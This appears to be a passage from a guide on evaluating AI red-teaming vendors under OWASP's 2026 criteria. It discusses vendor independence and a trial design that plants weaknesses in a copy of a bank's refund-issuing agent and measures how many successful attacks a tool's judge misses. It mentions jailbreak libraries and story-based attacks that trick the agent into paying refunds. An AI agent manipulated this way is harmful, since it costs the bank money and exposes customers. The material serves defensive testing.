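OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published on February 4, 2026, is meant to help buyers evaluate red-teaming vendors and tools. According to Help Net Security, good signs include multi-turn attacks that the vendor can reproduce, tests written for the customer's own system, and a person who verifies the most serious findings. Bad signs include a stock jailbreak library that the vendor passes off as its own work, a promise of complete coverage, tests that check what an agent writes but not what it does, and scores whose severity ratings nobody can explain or reproduce.

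OWASP separates simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones, such as agents that use tools. usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) argues that this division is too broad, since an apparently simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real actions. The bank's agent, for example, looks like an ordinary customer-service chatbot but can issue refunds, so the bank should apply the advanced criteria. usd also thinks the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the websites and other software around the model. usd sells manual security tests, so it benefits if buyers agree, but its point about the surrounding software is sound.

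It is hard to tell which vendors helped write the criteria, because OWASP's page for the guide lists no contributors. Vendors do support the larger project that produced the guide. In March, OWASP (2026) listed F5, Fujitsu, NeuralTrust and Straiker among the project's new sponsors, and CalypsoAI, SPLX and Lakera among its former sponsors. Sponsorship doesn't show that a company influenced this guide.

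Vendors have contributed to other parts of the project. NeuralTrust (2026) announced in July that it had contributed to OWASP's red-teaming manual, and Fujitsu, which is developing its own vulnerability scanners, told OWASP that it contributes to the guidelines and uses them in its products. Modalavalasa (2026), in *OWASP Q2 2026 AI Update*, describes himself as an active contributor and notes that his employer, Straiker, appears in all three of the project's lists of security products. Vendors bring useful knowledge of these tools, but their involvement could also lead to criteria that suit the products they already sell.

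Neither OWASP's summary nor Help Net Security's account mentions who owns a vendor or whether the vendor also sells guardrails, so the bank should add the six questions about independence to OWASP's list.

### Trying out a tool before buying it

A vendor can answer every question well and still sell a poor tool. The bank can check the tool by designing and paying for its own trial on a copy of its agent.

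The bank's engineers first plant 20 weaknesses in the copy and hide the list from the vendor. They should also add a few harmless decoys, such as an unusual goodwill refund that the bank's policy allows, to see whether the tool raises false alarms.

Before the trial starts, the bank should write down which weaknesses matter most. Suppose eight of the 20 planted weaknesses could cost money or expose customer data. Tool A finds 14 of the 20 but only three of those eight, while tool B finds 11 of the 20 and seven of the eight. Tool B looks better at preventing losses, despite its lower total. With only eight such weaknesses, chance could explain much of the difference, so the bank should plant more of them before choosing a tool.

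People then label a sample of the replies without seeing the tool's verdicts. The sample has to include replies that the tool passed. Suppose tool A flags 110 replies, and the reviewers confirm that 100 are real successes. It passes another 5,000. The reviewers read 200 of these, chosen at random, and find six successful attacks, or 3%. That suggests the judge missed

3% × 5,000 = 150

successful attacks and caught only 100 out of about 250, or 40%. Because six is a small number, the 95% interval for the missed attacks runs from about 55 to 320, so the judge could have caught anywhere from 24% to 65%. Even the top of that range would be a reason to ask the vendor for a better judge, or to correct the reported success rate for the judge's errors.

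The second tool should have a different owner and a different source of attacks. The bank can give both tools the same goals and have each tool's judge score both sets of conversations. If tool B's judge finds a paid refund in a conversation that tool A passed, and a reviewer agrees, tool A's judge is at fault. If tool B gets refunds with stories that tool A never tried, tool A's attacks are at fault. The bank may be able to fix a weak judge by changing its model, so a weak attack generator is a better reason to reject the tool.

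The trial contract should let the bank keep the full logs and share the results with its regulator and other banks. The bank should plant new weaknesses before it renews the contract, because a vendor that has seen the old ones could tune its tool to find them.
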